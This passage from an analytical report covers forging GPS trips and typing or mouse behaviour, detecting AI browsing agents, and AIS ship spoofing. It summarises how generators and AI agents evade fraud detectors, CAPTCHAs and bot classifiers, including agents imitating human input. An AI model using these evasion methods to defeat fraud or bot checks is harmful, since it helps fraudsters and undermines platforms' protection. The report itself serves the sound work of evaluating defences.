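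*Road-Guided Stochastic Interpolants for Refined Trajectory Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoadSI, a system designed to keep generated trips on the road and trained on taxi records from Shenzhen, Porto and Chengdu. Given a start and a destination, a small diffusion model first drafts a path. A second stage moves the draft towards the patterns of real trips. Halfway through, it also begins to pull stray points back to the nearest road, and the permitted distance from the road shrinks as the stage proceeds. A third stage adds the times, adjusting the pace (seconds per metre) along the route so that the car's speed can vary.

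RoadSI scored 0.930 in Shenzhen and 0.993 in Porto on the density score in Wang and colleagues, where higher is better. The best of six earlier generators scored 0.897 and 0.982. RoadSI has under 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its code is public, so cost is not much of an obstacle to using it.

RoadSI's output would still have weaknesses as a forgery. The taxis reported their positions every 15 to 30 seconds, and Wang and colleagues brought every trip up to 200 points by adding points along straight lines between those positions. In a trip with only 20 recorded points, about nine in ten of the final points are therefore interpolated, so the training data contain very little about how a car moves from one second to the next. The timing stage also uses only the length of the route, the length of each piece and how far along the car is. Without the hour or the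 traffic, it would time a trip at 3 a.m. the same way as one at rush hour.

*TrajFlow* (2026) generates trips across a whole country. *TrajDLM* (2026) produces trips as sequences of road segments and is suited to making thousands at a time. A model trained on its synthetic trips predicted real travellers' next road segments nearly as well as a model trained on real data. *Coarse-to-Fine Multi-Resolution Diffusion Models for Trajectory Generation in Urban Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting destinations. These results show that the synthetic trips are useful as a collection, but not that a detector would accept any particular one. A dataset can have the right averages and still include implausible trips, such as an accountant visiting a warehouse at four every morning.

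Li, Tran and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the usual tests in *TrajGenAgent*. Their system generates one person's day. A language model reads examples of the person's past days and proposes a sequence of activities, such as home, work, gym and home. Fixed rules then choose places at distances that suit the person's habits, calculate travel times and check that the day fits together, while the language model helps to estimate how long each visit lasts. This directly challenges detectors that compare people with their own past. But the forger needs data on the person's past days, which a driver forging his own record has and a thief with a stolen login may not.

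Li and colleagues tested the realism of the generated days with two anomaly detectors, including ICAD, which looks for individual visits that don't fit. They report that their system avoided detectable artefacts, while some rival generators matched the overall statistics but still produced anomalous days. A newer detector, *TraXion* (2026), beat ICAD by 0.431 in average precision at finding anomalous people in simulated data from Los Angeles. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector ranks true anomalies above everything else. A newer detector might therefore catch a forged day that got past ICAD.

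Detection is still not easy. *TraXion*'s reported gains put its average precision at only about 0.41 on two other simulated cities, and several older methods scored close to zero in Los Angeles.

The most informative test of forgeries against detectors is in *Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024), which came from a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The software learns rules about what would be unusual for a person, such as going from a school to a barn. It then searches for a journey that breaks as few of these rules as possible while still putting the person in certain places at certain times. A government team inserted 113 of these journeys into two months of simulated movement in each of Knoxville, Singapore, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Nine detectors built by other contractors then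 searched the data for them.

In most cases the detectors found fewer than 40% of the anomalous people, which met the government's standard for a successful forgery. They were often better at finding individual false positions. Bavikadi and colleagues think this is because their software planned only the main junctions and landmarks, and a cruder procedure filled in the points between them. RoadSI's straight lines could make it detectable in much the same place.

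Detectors from the teams that had built the simulated cities also seemed to have an advantage. This fits the argument about transfer, since those teams knew more about normal behaviour there than the forgers did. A real platform may have a similar advantage in its own city. But simulated people are probably more regular than real ones, which could make anomalies easier to find than in practice.

The main change for platforms is that forgers no longer need a separate old trip or navigation route for each forgery. A generator can supply as many different trips as they like, so a search for near-copies finds nothing. This particularly helps someone running Sybil devices, because each phone can have its own routine.

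### Would retraining on forgeries solve it?

An obvious defence is *adversarial training*, which means collecting good forgeries, labelling them as fake and retraining the detector on them. This would probably have improved the classifiers that Yang and colleagues defeated, which had been trained only on crude fakes.

Research on self-driving cars has examined this question further than research on fraud has. These cars predict where other vehicles will go, and an attacker can mislead them by driving slightly oddly. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) kept the altered paths within the normal range of speed and acceleration and within one metre of the original, but raised the prediction error by about 150%. However, acceleration changed unusually often in the altered paths, which could give them away. Smoothing the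 paths and adding random disturbances to the training data reduced the error under attack by 28%. The researchers decided against adversarial training because it was resource-intensive and generalised poorly to attacks with other goals.

Later attacks have made such paths harder to spot. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) requires the car to drive realistically after the prediction as well as before it. Forging records is easier than these attacks because nobody has to drive the path.

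*Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (2022) used adversarial training against shifts to the right, shifts forward and random deviations. Defence is harder when the attacker picks a fourth kind. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared detectors trained on known anomalies with detectors trained only on normal driving, and report that their methods could also detect unseen patterns. But the two patterns in their study, random and sideways deviations, came from the same kind of optimisation, and a new attacker's forgeries could differ from known ones by much more than these two differ from each other.

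The forger can also retrain. *NetGuise* (2026) shows what can happen when both sides do, using internet traffic that a program disguises to get past a censor's classifier. In each round, the classifier trains on the latest disguised traffic, and the disguising program then trains against the new classifier. On the study's measure of evasion, the classifier recovered 19.6% in the first round, then 10.4%, 5.6% and 3.3% in the next three, so retraining kept helping, but by less each time. A platform might do better than the censor because a forged trip has to fit a real city, while disguised traffic only has to deliver its contents. But it would have worse training data, since it mostly gets to train on forgeries it has already caught and not on representative examples, as the censor's classifier did.

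There is a mathematical limit as well. Let V be the total variation distance between real and forged trips, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then, for any detector that uses only these data,

share of forgeries caught − share of honest trips flagged ≤ V

If V is 0.1, a detector that catches half the forgeries must flag at least 40% of honest trips. Retraining can't change this, because it can only find differences that exist. Nobody knows V for today's best generators, and it may still be large. The platform can increase V by collecting another signal that is hard to fake.

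### What a fair test looks like

Most published detectors are tested on much easier cases than this. Researchers rarely have confirmed forgeries to work with, so they make their own anomalies. *CoBAD* (2025) notes that none of the five public movement datasets it lists has labelled anomalies. *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds large and small detours to normal trips, or joins the first half of one trip to the second half of another.

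*Geometry-Informed Maritime Anomaly Detection Using Probabilistic Roadmaps* (2026) uses several formulas to alter ship tracks. One adds a regular wave about 170 metres high to the track, with settings chosen to give "moderate yet detectable deviations". Another roughly doubles a ship's speed near undersea cables. The study sensibly uses similar numbers of each type so that the detector doesn't specialise in one. Even so, a high score would show only that the detector recognises those formulas, and a forger trying to hide would not choose deviations for being detectable.

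The same gap appears in computer security. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports strong results from two detectors that monitor the timing of network messages. They do well because the attack under study changes only timing. The paper acknowledges that the attacker didn't know about the detectors, and that one who did could alter something else.

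In an *adaptive test*, the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) reports such a test of a detector for altered images, which tracks how an image's classification error changes across a series of models. The attacker had access to all those models and also optimised the altered image so that its errors would follow the same course as those of the untouched one. The detector still caught up to 95.2% of altered images, while rejecting 2.44% of genuine ones. This suggests that knowing the defence isn't always enough to defeat it, but the people who built the detector also designed the attack, and someone else might have designed a better one.

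A test for a ride-hailing platform should therefore use separate teams, as IARPA did. The forgers also need a goal that earns them money, such as getting paid for 15 kilometres after driving 12. Otherwise they can succeed with a trip so close to the truth that it earns them nothing. The test could start by giving the forgers only public data, then let them see the detector's decisions, and finally give them the whole detector. The difference in their success between stages would show how much of the platform's protection depends on secrecy.

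The honest trips in a test matter as much as the forged ones. They should come from people and months the detector has never seen, and include night workers, couriers and people who have just moved house. The platform should set the false positive rate before counting how many forgeries the detector catches. Yang and colleagues tested their countermeasure on a set of trips that was half fake. That mix is convenient for comparing methods but of little use to a platform where only one trip in a thousand is forged, because most flags can then be wrong even if the detector is accurate.

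Both teams should then be allowed to retrain for several rounds, with a record of the time, money and accounts the forger loses on each attempt. If a forger loses 40 accounts before one false trip gets paid, the detector may be well worth running, even if it cannot distinguish that trip from a real one.

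## Can typing, mouse movement and other device behaviour be faked?

A forged trip has to fit the roads and traffic of a real city, and a platform can compare it with other people's trips. A detector has much less to check typing and mouse movement against, because no map shows where a cursor should go and there is usually no independent record of its movement.

Websites use these signals to tell people from programs, or *bots*, which might otherwise buy up concert tickets or try thousands of stolen passwords. Banks also use them to confirm that the account holder is present, a technique called *behavioural biometrics*. Some employers use them to check whether staff are working.

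### What the software records

The software records when each key is pressed and released. Suppose a customer types "th". She presses t at 0 milliseconds and h at 90, then releases t at 110 and h at 195. Her hold times are 110 and 105 milliseconds, and the gap between the presses is 90. She also pressed h before releasing t, as people often do, whereas a simple program releases each key before pressing the next.

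For the mouse, the main features are speed and curvature. If a cursor travels 660 pixels to reach a button 600 pixels away, its straightness is 600 / 660, or 0.91, where 1 is a perfect line. Speed often tells more. People accelerate, slow down near the button and make small corrections at the end. Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020), in *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse*, treat such a movement as a sum of overlapping strokes. The speed of one stroke at time t is

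v(t) = D / (σ√(2π) · (t − t₀)) · exp(−(ln(t − t₀) − μ)² / 2σ²)

where D is the distance the stroke covers, t₀ is its starting time, and μ and σ set its timing and spread. The curve rises quickly and falls more slowly. When Acien and colleagues fitted it to an artificial straight-line movement, the strokes came out wider and more symmetrical than those of a human hand. Their detector summarises the strokes of each movement in 37 features.

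On a phone, the equivalent signals are the speed and shape of a swipe, the pressure of the finger and the tilt of the device. Swipes are simpler than mouse movements and phones record them in less detail, so each swipe contains less information.

All these features also vary for innocent reasons. A customer types differently on a new keyboard, with cold hands or with a broken wrist.

### Any person or one particular person

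A bot only has to look like some human to get past a detector, so recordings of other people are enough. Large collections of these recordings already exist for research. In *BeCAPTCHA-Type*, DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2023) used a dataset of 136 million keystroke events to generate artificial typing, then trained bot detectors on it. They compared their method with a universal model of typing and with models of individual users.

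A thief who wants to pass as a particular customer needs data on her. He might get it from a program on her computer or a website that records her typing. This takes more work than downloading a dataset, and he has to repeat it for each victim.

A bot detector has to accept almost everybody, including slow typists and people with a tremor, so an imitator has a wide range to aim for. A bank can set a narrower range for each customer, but the customer will sometimes fall outside it. Suppose the bank accepts an average hold time between 85 and 105 milliseconds. If people's averages follow a bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20, about 30% of strangers would pass. If the bank required a match on five independent features, each equally selective, about one stranger in 400 would pass. But if the customer misses each range in 5% of her sessions, she fails at least one of the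 five in 23% of them. Real detectors usually combine the features into one score, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

An imitator who can reproduce her typing would pass 77% of the time in this example, as often as she does. The figure of one in 400 applies only to strangers who type in their own way. Published accuracy figures may have the same limit. Acien and colleagues cite earlier work that recognised users from their mouse movements at login with up to 95% accuracy, and work combining mouse and keyboard that reached up to 98%. If the impostors in such tests were simply other volunteers, these figures don't measure how well the systems detect a thief who replays a recording of the user's behaviour.

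Recognising individuals helps against human impostors, whom a bot detector will let through. CAPTCHA farms employ people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (2023) proposes comparing mouse movements to detect when a different person has solved the puzzle. The method needs an average of 18.5 seconds of movement per sample, which is longer than many logins take. Such comparisons also don't help when a customer enters a payment herself while a swindler tells her over the phone what to type.

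### Two early experiments

In October 2018, Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1 instead of setting a puzzle. A score near 1 means the visitor is probably human. In *Hacking Google reCAPTCHA v3 using Reinforcement Learning*, Akrout, Feriani and Akrout (2019) built a program that learned to earn high scores by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. They treated the page as a grid on which the program could move the cursor up, down, left or right until it reached a checkbox, and used the score as the reward.

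The program reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.9 in 97.4% of 1,000 runs on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. For larger screens, they applied the same trained program to one small grid after another, and it still succeeded in 96.7% of runs on 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. When the cursor jumped ten pixels at a time, the program failed in more than 20% of runs.

This seems to show that a machine can learn to move a mouse like a person, but the score also depended on other things. Akrout and colleagues got low scores whenever automation software controlled the browser, even when a human used the mouse. Connecting through an anonymising network lowered the score to about 0.3, and logging in to a Google account raised it. They don't report a comparison with a straight path, so it's unclear how much the learning contributed.

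Later work suggests that it may not have contributed much. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) found that the older version, which sets picture puzzles, set fewer of them when the cursor moved, even in straight lines. In early 2026, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that three ordinary browser automation programs passed reCAPTCHA v3. They attribute this to browser settings close enough to a real visitor's. Each site chooses its own pass mark, though, so the programs may have needed a score below 0.9 to pass.

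Acien and colleagues built a detector to tell human mouse movements from artificial ones. They took about 5,000 movements from 58 people who had clicked a series of buttons, and made 10,000 artificial ones. Half of the artificial movements came from simple formulas for the shape and speed of the path. The other half came from a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network is trained to produce fakes and another is trained to detect them, so that both improve. The detector was right 93% of the time on average from a single movement.

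The network's fakes looked very realistic to the researchers, but the detector caught them more easily than many of the formula-based ones, so how natural a fake looks to a person is a poor guide to whether software can detect it. The hardest fakes to detect followed a curved path, speeding up at the start and slowing down at the end. The detector's accuracy fell to 88% on one set of these.

Training data made an even larger difference. A detector that had learned only from real movements was right less than 70% of the time. When the researchers added fakes to the training data, accuracy rose to as much as 98.2%. But the test fakes came from the same generators as the training fakes, so this accuracy reflects how well the detector recognises known methods of imitation. New methods keep appearing, such as *DMTG* (2024), which uses diffusion networks to generate human-like mouse paths.

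### How well can websites detect AI agents?

An AI browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser for its user. It reads a page, decides what to do, and clicks and types until it has finished the task. These agents run real browsers, sometimes on the user's own computer, so the network address and browser version may look ordinary.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. The students' cursors moved continuously, while the agents' jumped straight to where they clicked. Some agents pasted text or filled a whole field at once. Three that typed key by key left average gaps of 1.4 to 9.5 milliseconds between keys, much shorter and more regular than the students'.

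A classifier using 50 such features could tell the students from the agents, and the agents from one another, almost perfectly. It scored 0.9994 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task that was not in its training data, the score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of the drop may come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less if a website only needs to tell whether a human is present.

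Adding browser details such as fonts and screen size brought the score on new tasks back to between 0.93 and 0.97, though this may partly reflect the small number of computers on which the agents ran. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data using browser and device features. The chance that a classifier ranked a random agent session as more suspicious than a random human one was 0.980 for unfamiliar browser configurations but only 0.618 for unfamiliar devices, where guessing would give 0.5.

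Agents' behaviour also differs between studies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that some agents that work from screenshots moved the cursor from one click to the next rather than making it jump. A rule that identifies agents by jumping cursors would miss these, and any software update could change agents' behaviour again.

Older detectors also struggle with AI agents because engineers trained them to sort visitors into humans and conventional bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such classifiers on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human, while the fourth classified them all as bots. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, three types of classifier identified the agents without error. They attributed the improvement to the extra category, but adding it also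 meant training on examples of agents, which may have helped just as much.

Choudhary and colleagues could still detect the agent when it replayed real people's cursor movements, because the automation software did not produce the full stream of events that a physical mouse does. The classifier had therefore learned to recognise the software that delivered the clicks. The comparison also favoured the detector, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs while the agent was filling in forms and reading web pages, so some of the difference could be due to the tasks.

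The agents in these studies mostly made little effort to hide, or hid in ways the researchers had anticipated. Nilforushan and colleagues found that two published detectors, one of them FP-Agent, classified an agent as human once it imitated human input, although the timing between its actions still differed from people's. That timing difference needs testing on more people, because the form-filling comparison used only 11 sessions by six people. Behavioural detection now works well against many off-the-shelf agents on familiar tasks, but it gives weak protection against somebody who sets out to defeat it. Only an adaptive test can show how weak that protection is, as with forged journeys.

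### Automated does not mean fraudulent

Many people use agents for legitimate tasks. A customer may ask one to renew her insurance or book a train, and she has authorised everything it does. Even if a detector correctly reports that a program is producing the input, blocking her would be a mistake.

As agents spread, a report that a login is automated becomes much weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's million logins are fraudulent, and programs carry out 800 of those. If 0.1% of the honest logins (999) are also automated, a perfect bot detector flags 1,799 logins, of which 44% are fraudulent. If agents become popular and 5% of honest logins are automated, the detector flags 50,750 logins, still without error, but only 1.6% of them are fraudulent.

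A human at the keyboard may still be dishonest, as CAPTCHA farms show. The bank needs to know whether the customer authorised the action, and it can't determine that from how long each key is held down. If she uses a software agent, its typing won't match her profile even when she is supervising it. If the bank adds the agent's sessions to her profile as normal behaviour, a thief who uses the same agent may match the profile too.

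### Looking busy

Employers usually monitor keyboards and mice to check whether employees are working, not to verify who they are, but input is only a rough proxy for work. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the American bank Wells Fargo had dismissed more than a dozen employees from its wealth- and investment-management business. According to a regulatory filing, the dismissals followed a review of allegations of "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work".

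The filing doesn't explain how they did it or how much work they left undone. Morrow suggests in *Wells Fargo fired a dozen people accused of faking keyboard strokes* that they may have used a mouse jiggler, a device that keeps the screen active and costs about $20.

Activity can be easy to fake. Suppose an employer's software marks someone as away after five minutes without input. One small movement every four minutes, or 120 in an eight-hour day, would make an employee who isn't working appear present all day. A colleague who spends an hour reading a contract on paper would wrongly be marked as away for 55 minutes of it.

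The employer could look for movements that are too regular, but a jiggler with more varied movements would pass. Even a flawless detector would show only that a person was moving the mouse, which an employee can do while watching television. Weckert's cart of phones exploited the same weakness, since the recorded movements were real but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong.

Later reports are vaguer about who did what. *Mouse jiggling, email scheduling and unnecessary meetings* (Cawley, 2026) lists the three practices in its title among the tricks that remote workers allegedly use to look busy. Scheduled emails and unnecessary meetings are real activity, so no check for fake input would reveal them. Unnecessary meetings also waste other people's time, so they harm the employer more than mouse jiggling does. A manager who reviews finished work avoids most of these problems, although some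 jobs produce little that anyone can count by the end of a week.

### Puzzles, longer observation and signatures

Interactive challenges are the oldest defence against bots, and AI agents have made them much less effective. Fayolle and colleagues ran six agents on test websites protected by CAPTCHAs, services that silently check the browser, or *proof of work*, which makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page opens. All six got past the proof of work, as expected, because they use ordinary browsers on ordinary computers. Proof of work requires a lot of computation from a bot that visits a site a million times, but very little for a single visit. One CAPTCHA stopped three of the six agents, but two agents got past every defence, including combinations of defences.

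Some agents offered a stealth mode meant to hide automation, but it often made them easier to detect. The altered settings could contradict one another, and one agent's stealth traffic came from network addresses that were already on blocklists. Websites can use these flaws to detect the agents, at least until developers fix them. Harder puzzles are a less attractive defence because they also keep people out, especially those with poor eyesight or other impairments.

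When an agent tries to send money, a bank can replace the puzzle with a request for approval, showing the customer the amount and the recipient in its own app and asking her to confirm. This works whether a person or a program filled in the form, but it doesn't protect a customer whom a scammer has already persuaded to send the money.

Continuous checking compares behaviour throughout a session instead of only at login. It can catch a thief who takes over after the customer has logged in, and it forces an imitator to stay convincing for longer. The gaps between actions, where the imitation in the study by Nilforushan and colleagues still fell short, also become more informative as a session goes on. But the evidence takes time to collect, and a thief can send a payment before there is enough of it. The FP-Agent classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best performance,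 or one minute when it also used facts about the browser.

Repeated checks also flag more honest customers by mistake. If each check wrongly flags 0.5% of honest customers and a session contains 20 independent checks, about 9.5% of honest sessions get at least one flag. A bank can reduce these false flags by adding up the evidence and acting only on the total, but it then reacts more slowly to a real takeover.

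Websites can recognise agents without guesswork if the agents' operators are willing to identify them with signed requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a protocol for this, widely called Web Bot Auth. The operator keeps a private cryptographic key and publishes the matching public key at a known web address. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. The June version, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), requires each signature to cover the destination, its creation and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. Someone who copied a signature therefore could not use it on another site or after it expired. The protocol was still a working draft in September 2026.

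A valid signature proves who holds the key. Prosopo, which sells bot protection, points out in *Web Bot Auth* (2026) that it doesn't prove the agent's purpose is acceptable. It also doesn't prove that a particular customer asked for a particular purchase, so a bank or shop would need the customer's permission separately, preferably with a spending limit and an expiry date. Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as not taking part, so a missing signature isn't evidence of a human visitor.

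Operators also need a reason to sign their agents. Wang and colleagues turned on the free AI-bot controls offered by Cloudflare, a large web security company. The controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, and the other six finished their tasks. The blocked agent was on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. If websites use signatures mainly to decide which agents to block, an operator does better by leaving its agent unsigned. A site could reverse this incentive by letting signed agents do routine tasks, such as comparing prices or booking a seat, and making unsigned agents pass extra checks.

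## What do ship-tracking records show about falsified positions?

AIS messages don't carry signatures like those some AI agents attach to their requests, and a receiver cannot tell from the message alone who sent it or whether the position in it is true. False positions are still easier to study at sea than on land because outsiders can get the data, whereas a ride-hailing company keeps its drivers' trajectories private. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires AIS on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up their broadcasts. Satellites collect the broadcasts in mid-ocean, and several companies sell the data.

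In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) used one of these commercial feeds to make the first global measurement of large-scale spoofing at sea, covering more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

A ship's GNSS receiver calculates the ship's position, and its AIS transponder broadcasts that position with the ship's identity, speed and course. A hostile transmitter nearby can cause the receiver to calculate a false position, which the crew then see too. In self-spoofing, the receiver calculates the correct position, but somebody falsifies the AIS message.

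### Why not just switch it off?

A captain who wants to hide a port call can transmit a false track, which leaves no gap in the ship's record. The captain could also turn the transponder off, but insurers, ports and classification societies, which certify that ships are seaworthy, watch for gaps as a warning sign, and a tanker in sanctioned trade still needs insurance and somewhere to dock.

Many gaps in ship-tracking records have innocent causes, so missing reports are hard to interpret. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) used data from land stations that receive signals from ships up to about 200 kilometres away, so a ship further out may disappear from the data while still transmitting. The researchers often found reports missing between Cyprus and Israel, and could not tell whether crews had stopped reporting, the stations were too far away or someone was interfering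 with the radio signals.

The false track is meant for distant observers, such as sanctions officials and commodity analysts in other countries. A harbour pilot can see the tanker, but these observers may have only the satellite AIS record. According to Raymaker and colleagues, a short false stretch near the loading or discharge site can mislead them. In the Black Sea, the track is now probably also meant for Ukrainian drone crews, who have been attacking Russian shipping.

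Crews can combine switching off AIS with broadcasting false positions. *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) describes the tanker New Konk, which stopped transmitting in the East China Sea in April 2023. Ten days later its AIS showed it off southern China, but a satellite image showed that it had never left its original location. Maritime Optima's *Russian Spoofing in the Gulf of Oman has Become More Advanced* reports that the tanker Prisma broadcast a false position off Duqm, in southern Oman, during a transfer of Russian oil with another tanker, the Rozmarine. The Rozmarine had switched off its AIS, so a monitor looking for two ships side by side in AIS data would have missed the transfer.

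### Looking for movements no ship could make

Raymaker and colleagues first checked each ship on its own. They predicted where it should be next with a *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that alternates between predicting a position and correcting the prediction with the next report. In simplified form:

prediction = last estimate + estimated velocity × elapsed time

new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction)

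K is between 0 and 1, and is larger when the filter gives new reports more weight. The prediction assumes that speed and heading stay constant, which is reasonable for a few minutes because large ships are slow to turn or brake. A container ship heading east at 18 knots should be about 1.7 kilometres further east after three minutes. If the report puts it 12 kilometres north of that point, the error is 12 kilometres. The filter restarts when more than seven minutes pass between reports.

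A report counts as anomalous if it fails any of three tests:

- The position is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction.
- The speed is above 60 knots. Large commercial ships stay well under 30, and fast patrol boats sprint at 35 to 45.
- The position is on land, with a margin of 1 kilometre for ships near the coast.

Reflections and timing errors can shift a genuine position by hundreds of metres, so a limit of 1 or 2 kilometres would have flagged more ships that were not falsifying their positions. Even with a 5-kilometre limit, 36.1% of the vessels had at least one report that was too far from its predicted position, so a single such report is very weak evidence of falsification.

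For this reason, the researchers looked for persistent failures. An anomalous episode begins only when at least 70% of the points in a 30-minute window fail a test, which is 21 of 30 at one point a minute. It ends after 120 minutes without a failure.

The next stage compared ships. For each episode, the researchers drew a line from the last normal position before it to the first normal position after it, and marked where lines from different ships crossed. At least five crossings close together, within a radius of 50 kilometres, formed a potential hotspot. The radius comes from how far a transmitter on the ground can reach before the horizon blocks it, which in kilometres is roughly

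d ≈ 4.12 (√hₜ + √hᵣ)

where hₜ and hᵣ are the heights of the transmitter and the ship's antenna in metres. For a transmitter at 50 metres and an antenna at 20, d is about 48 kilometres. A transmitter on an aircraft reaches much further, and the method may then split one source into several hotspots.

### Thirty-one hotspots

The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, or about 0.7% of all vessels in the data. Half the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. Most of the affected vessels had one episode, but 8% had twenty or more.

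The ships' errors formed 31 hotspots, and Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence of spoofing strong in at least 22. For 13 of these, they found outside support such as incident reports or a match with the timing of a conflict. For the other nine, they found only a distinctive pattern, such as ships appearing to sail in near-perfect circles in the northern Caspian. One of the nine is off Kaliningrad, where Winkel and colleagues cite independent field observations of spoofing, so the evidence there is stronger than the grading suggests.

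False tracks in the Red Sea are especially hard to explain as separate equipment faults. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground there after its reported position had jumped to a straight false track. That January, the reported positions of the bulk carrier Charmous and at least 11 other ships had jumped in the same way near Port Sudan. The false tracks from the two periods follow the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre.

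The method's false alarm rate is harder to measure because there is no list of confirmed cases to test it against, a concern the conference reviewers also raised. The researchers instead examined 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. The method flagged 89 of about 90,600 ships, counting a ship again at each port it visited. Hamburg had the highest rate, 0.8%, because several ships there were broadcasting the same identity number, which made them look like one ship jumping between distant places.

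If the method wrongly flagged one ship in a thousand worldwide, about 370 of the 2,663 flagged ships, or one in seven, would be errors. The real share could be higher, since the check covered only the areas around the supposedly clean ports. The evidence for the hotspots is stronger than the evidence for individual vessels, because a shared identity number doesn't give dozens of other ships the same error at the same time. The study lists Hong Kong as one of the clean ports but also places a hotspot near it. The method flagged only 5 of the port's 5,900 ships, so low rates elsewhere may partly reflect spoofing that it missed.

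All 31 hotspots remained when the researchers changed the 5-kilometre limit to values from 2 to 10 kilometres. The persistence rule matters more. Requiring 90% of points to fail instead of 70% left only 17 hotspots.

### A second search, with more admitted errors

Winkel and colleagues built SeaSpoofFinder, a public tool, and ran it on AIS data from mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. The tool also looks first for impossible jumps and then for agreement between ships, but here agreement means that at least two ships jump from the same area (typically 10 kilometres in radius) to almost the same point (typically within 10 metres). The jumps don't have to persist for half an hour.

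The tool found repeated events around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, the Russian Black Sea coast and Haifa. It also detected a rare episode in Moscow, apparently from vessels on the river. Roughly a year apart, both studies found ships off Israel that seemed to jump to Queen Alia airport in Jordan. A crew would immediately notice such a large error, so the interference was probably aimed at drones or missiles and affected the ships incidentally.

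SeaSpoofFinder also flags many events around Amsterdam, in a pattern that seems to repeat daily, and Winkel and colleagues suspect data faults. One common fault sends a ship's reported position back to the port it left. The agreement rule removes the error when it affects one ship, but two affected ships from the same port appear to have jumped together, which is more likely at a busy port. Events near Stockholm may have the same cause. The researchers treat the results as hypotheses about spoofing and recommend that a person review them.

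SeaSpoofFinder's filters also cast doubt on one of the 22 hotspots in the larger study. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump thousands of kilometres due north, south, east or west. Raymaker and colleagues suggest spoofing, possibly from American tests or operations. SeaSpoofFinder would discard these jumps, because an error in sending or decoding a single coordinate also moves a ship along one axis. Public American data contain the same jumps, which makes a fault at one data company less likely but doesn't rule out errors in the messages themselves. The Panama Canal hotspot also lasted one day, 31 January. Both events fell on the last day of a month, which may be a coincidence, but a data-handling fault could produce a similar pattern.

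### Interference or self-spoofing?

When unrelated ships broadcast similar false positions at the same time, as twenty ships did in the Black Sea in 2017, it suggests outside interference, because a captain who falsifies his broadcasts changes only his own ship's record. In the study by Raymaker and colleagues, a typical hotspot contained ships of five types from 30 flag states. Such varied operators are unlikely to have falsified their positions in the same way at the same time.

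Comparing a ship's reported positions with those of nearby ships can also point to self-spoofing. The tanker Hyperion, which the United States, the EU and Britain sanctioned in 2025 for carrying Russian oil, appeared at inland positions near Vladivostok around the time of its voyages to China. Other ships on the route had no comparable errors, so a transmitter covering the whole area probably did not cause them. A faulty transponder would also affect only one ship, but it would have had to fail just when the Hyperion was approaching port. Although the inland positions were obviously false, they were still useful because they kept the ship's real location out of the record.

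Raymaker and colleagues compared the ships in their data with American, EU and British sanctions lists, and estimate that 16 to 215 sanctioned vessels were probably self-spoofing. The range reflects the strict and loose standards they also apply to hotspots. The lower figure includes only ships that had a full episode, with at least 70% of points anomalous over 30 minutes, while the upper figure includes any ship with at least one report that failed any of the three tests.

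The upper figure of 215 is therefore weak. If the data included 500 sanctioned ships that had ordinary errors as often as other ships, about 180 of them would have at least one report over the 5-kilometre limit without any falsification. The loose standard can count far more ships than the strict one, as in the Gulf of Mexico event, where 1,196 ships met the loose standard and 13 met the strict one. The true number could even be higher than 215, because a ship with a plausible false track may fail no test. The 16 are more credible, although a sanctioned tanker that calls at a Russian port can also be a victim of interference there.

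In October 2026, news reports described ships that falsified their own positions, and whose false positions agreed with one another. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), which reposts a summary of a Financial Times investigation, gives the example of the Russian-flagged tanker Pirop. On 27 August, it broadcast one position near the Bosphorus and another about 800 kilometres away. Turkey requires ships in the strait to transmit their positions, so some tankers briefly sent their true positions while continuing to send false ones.

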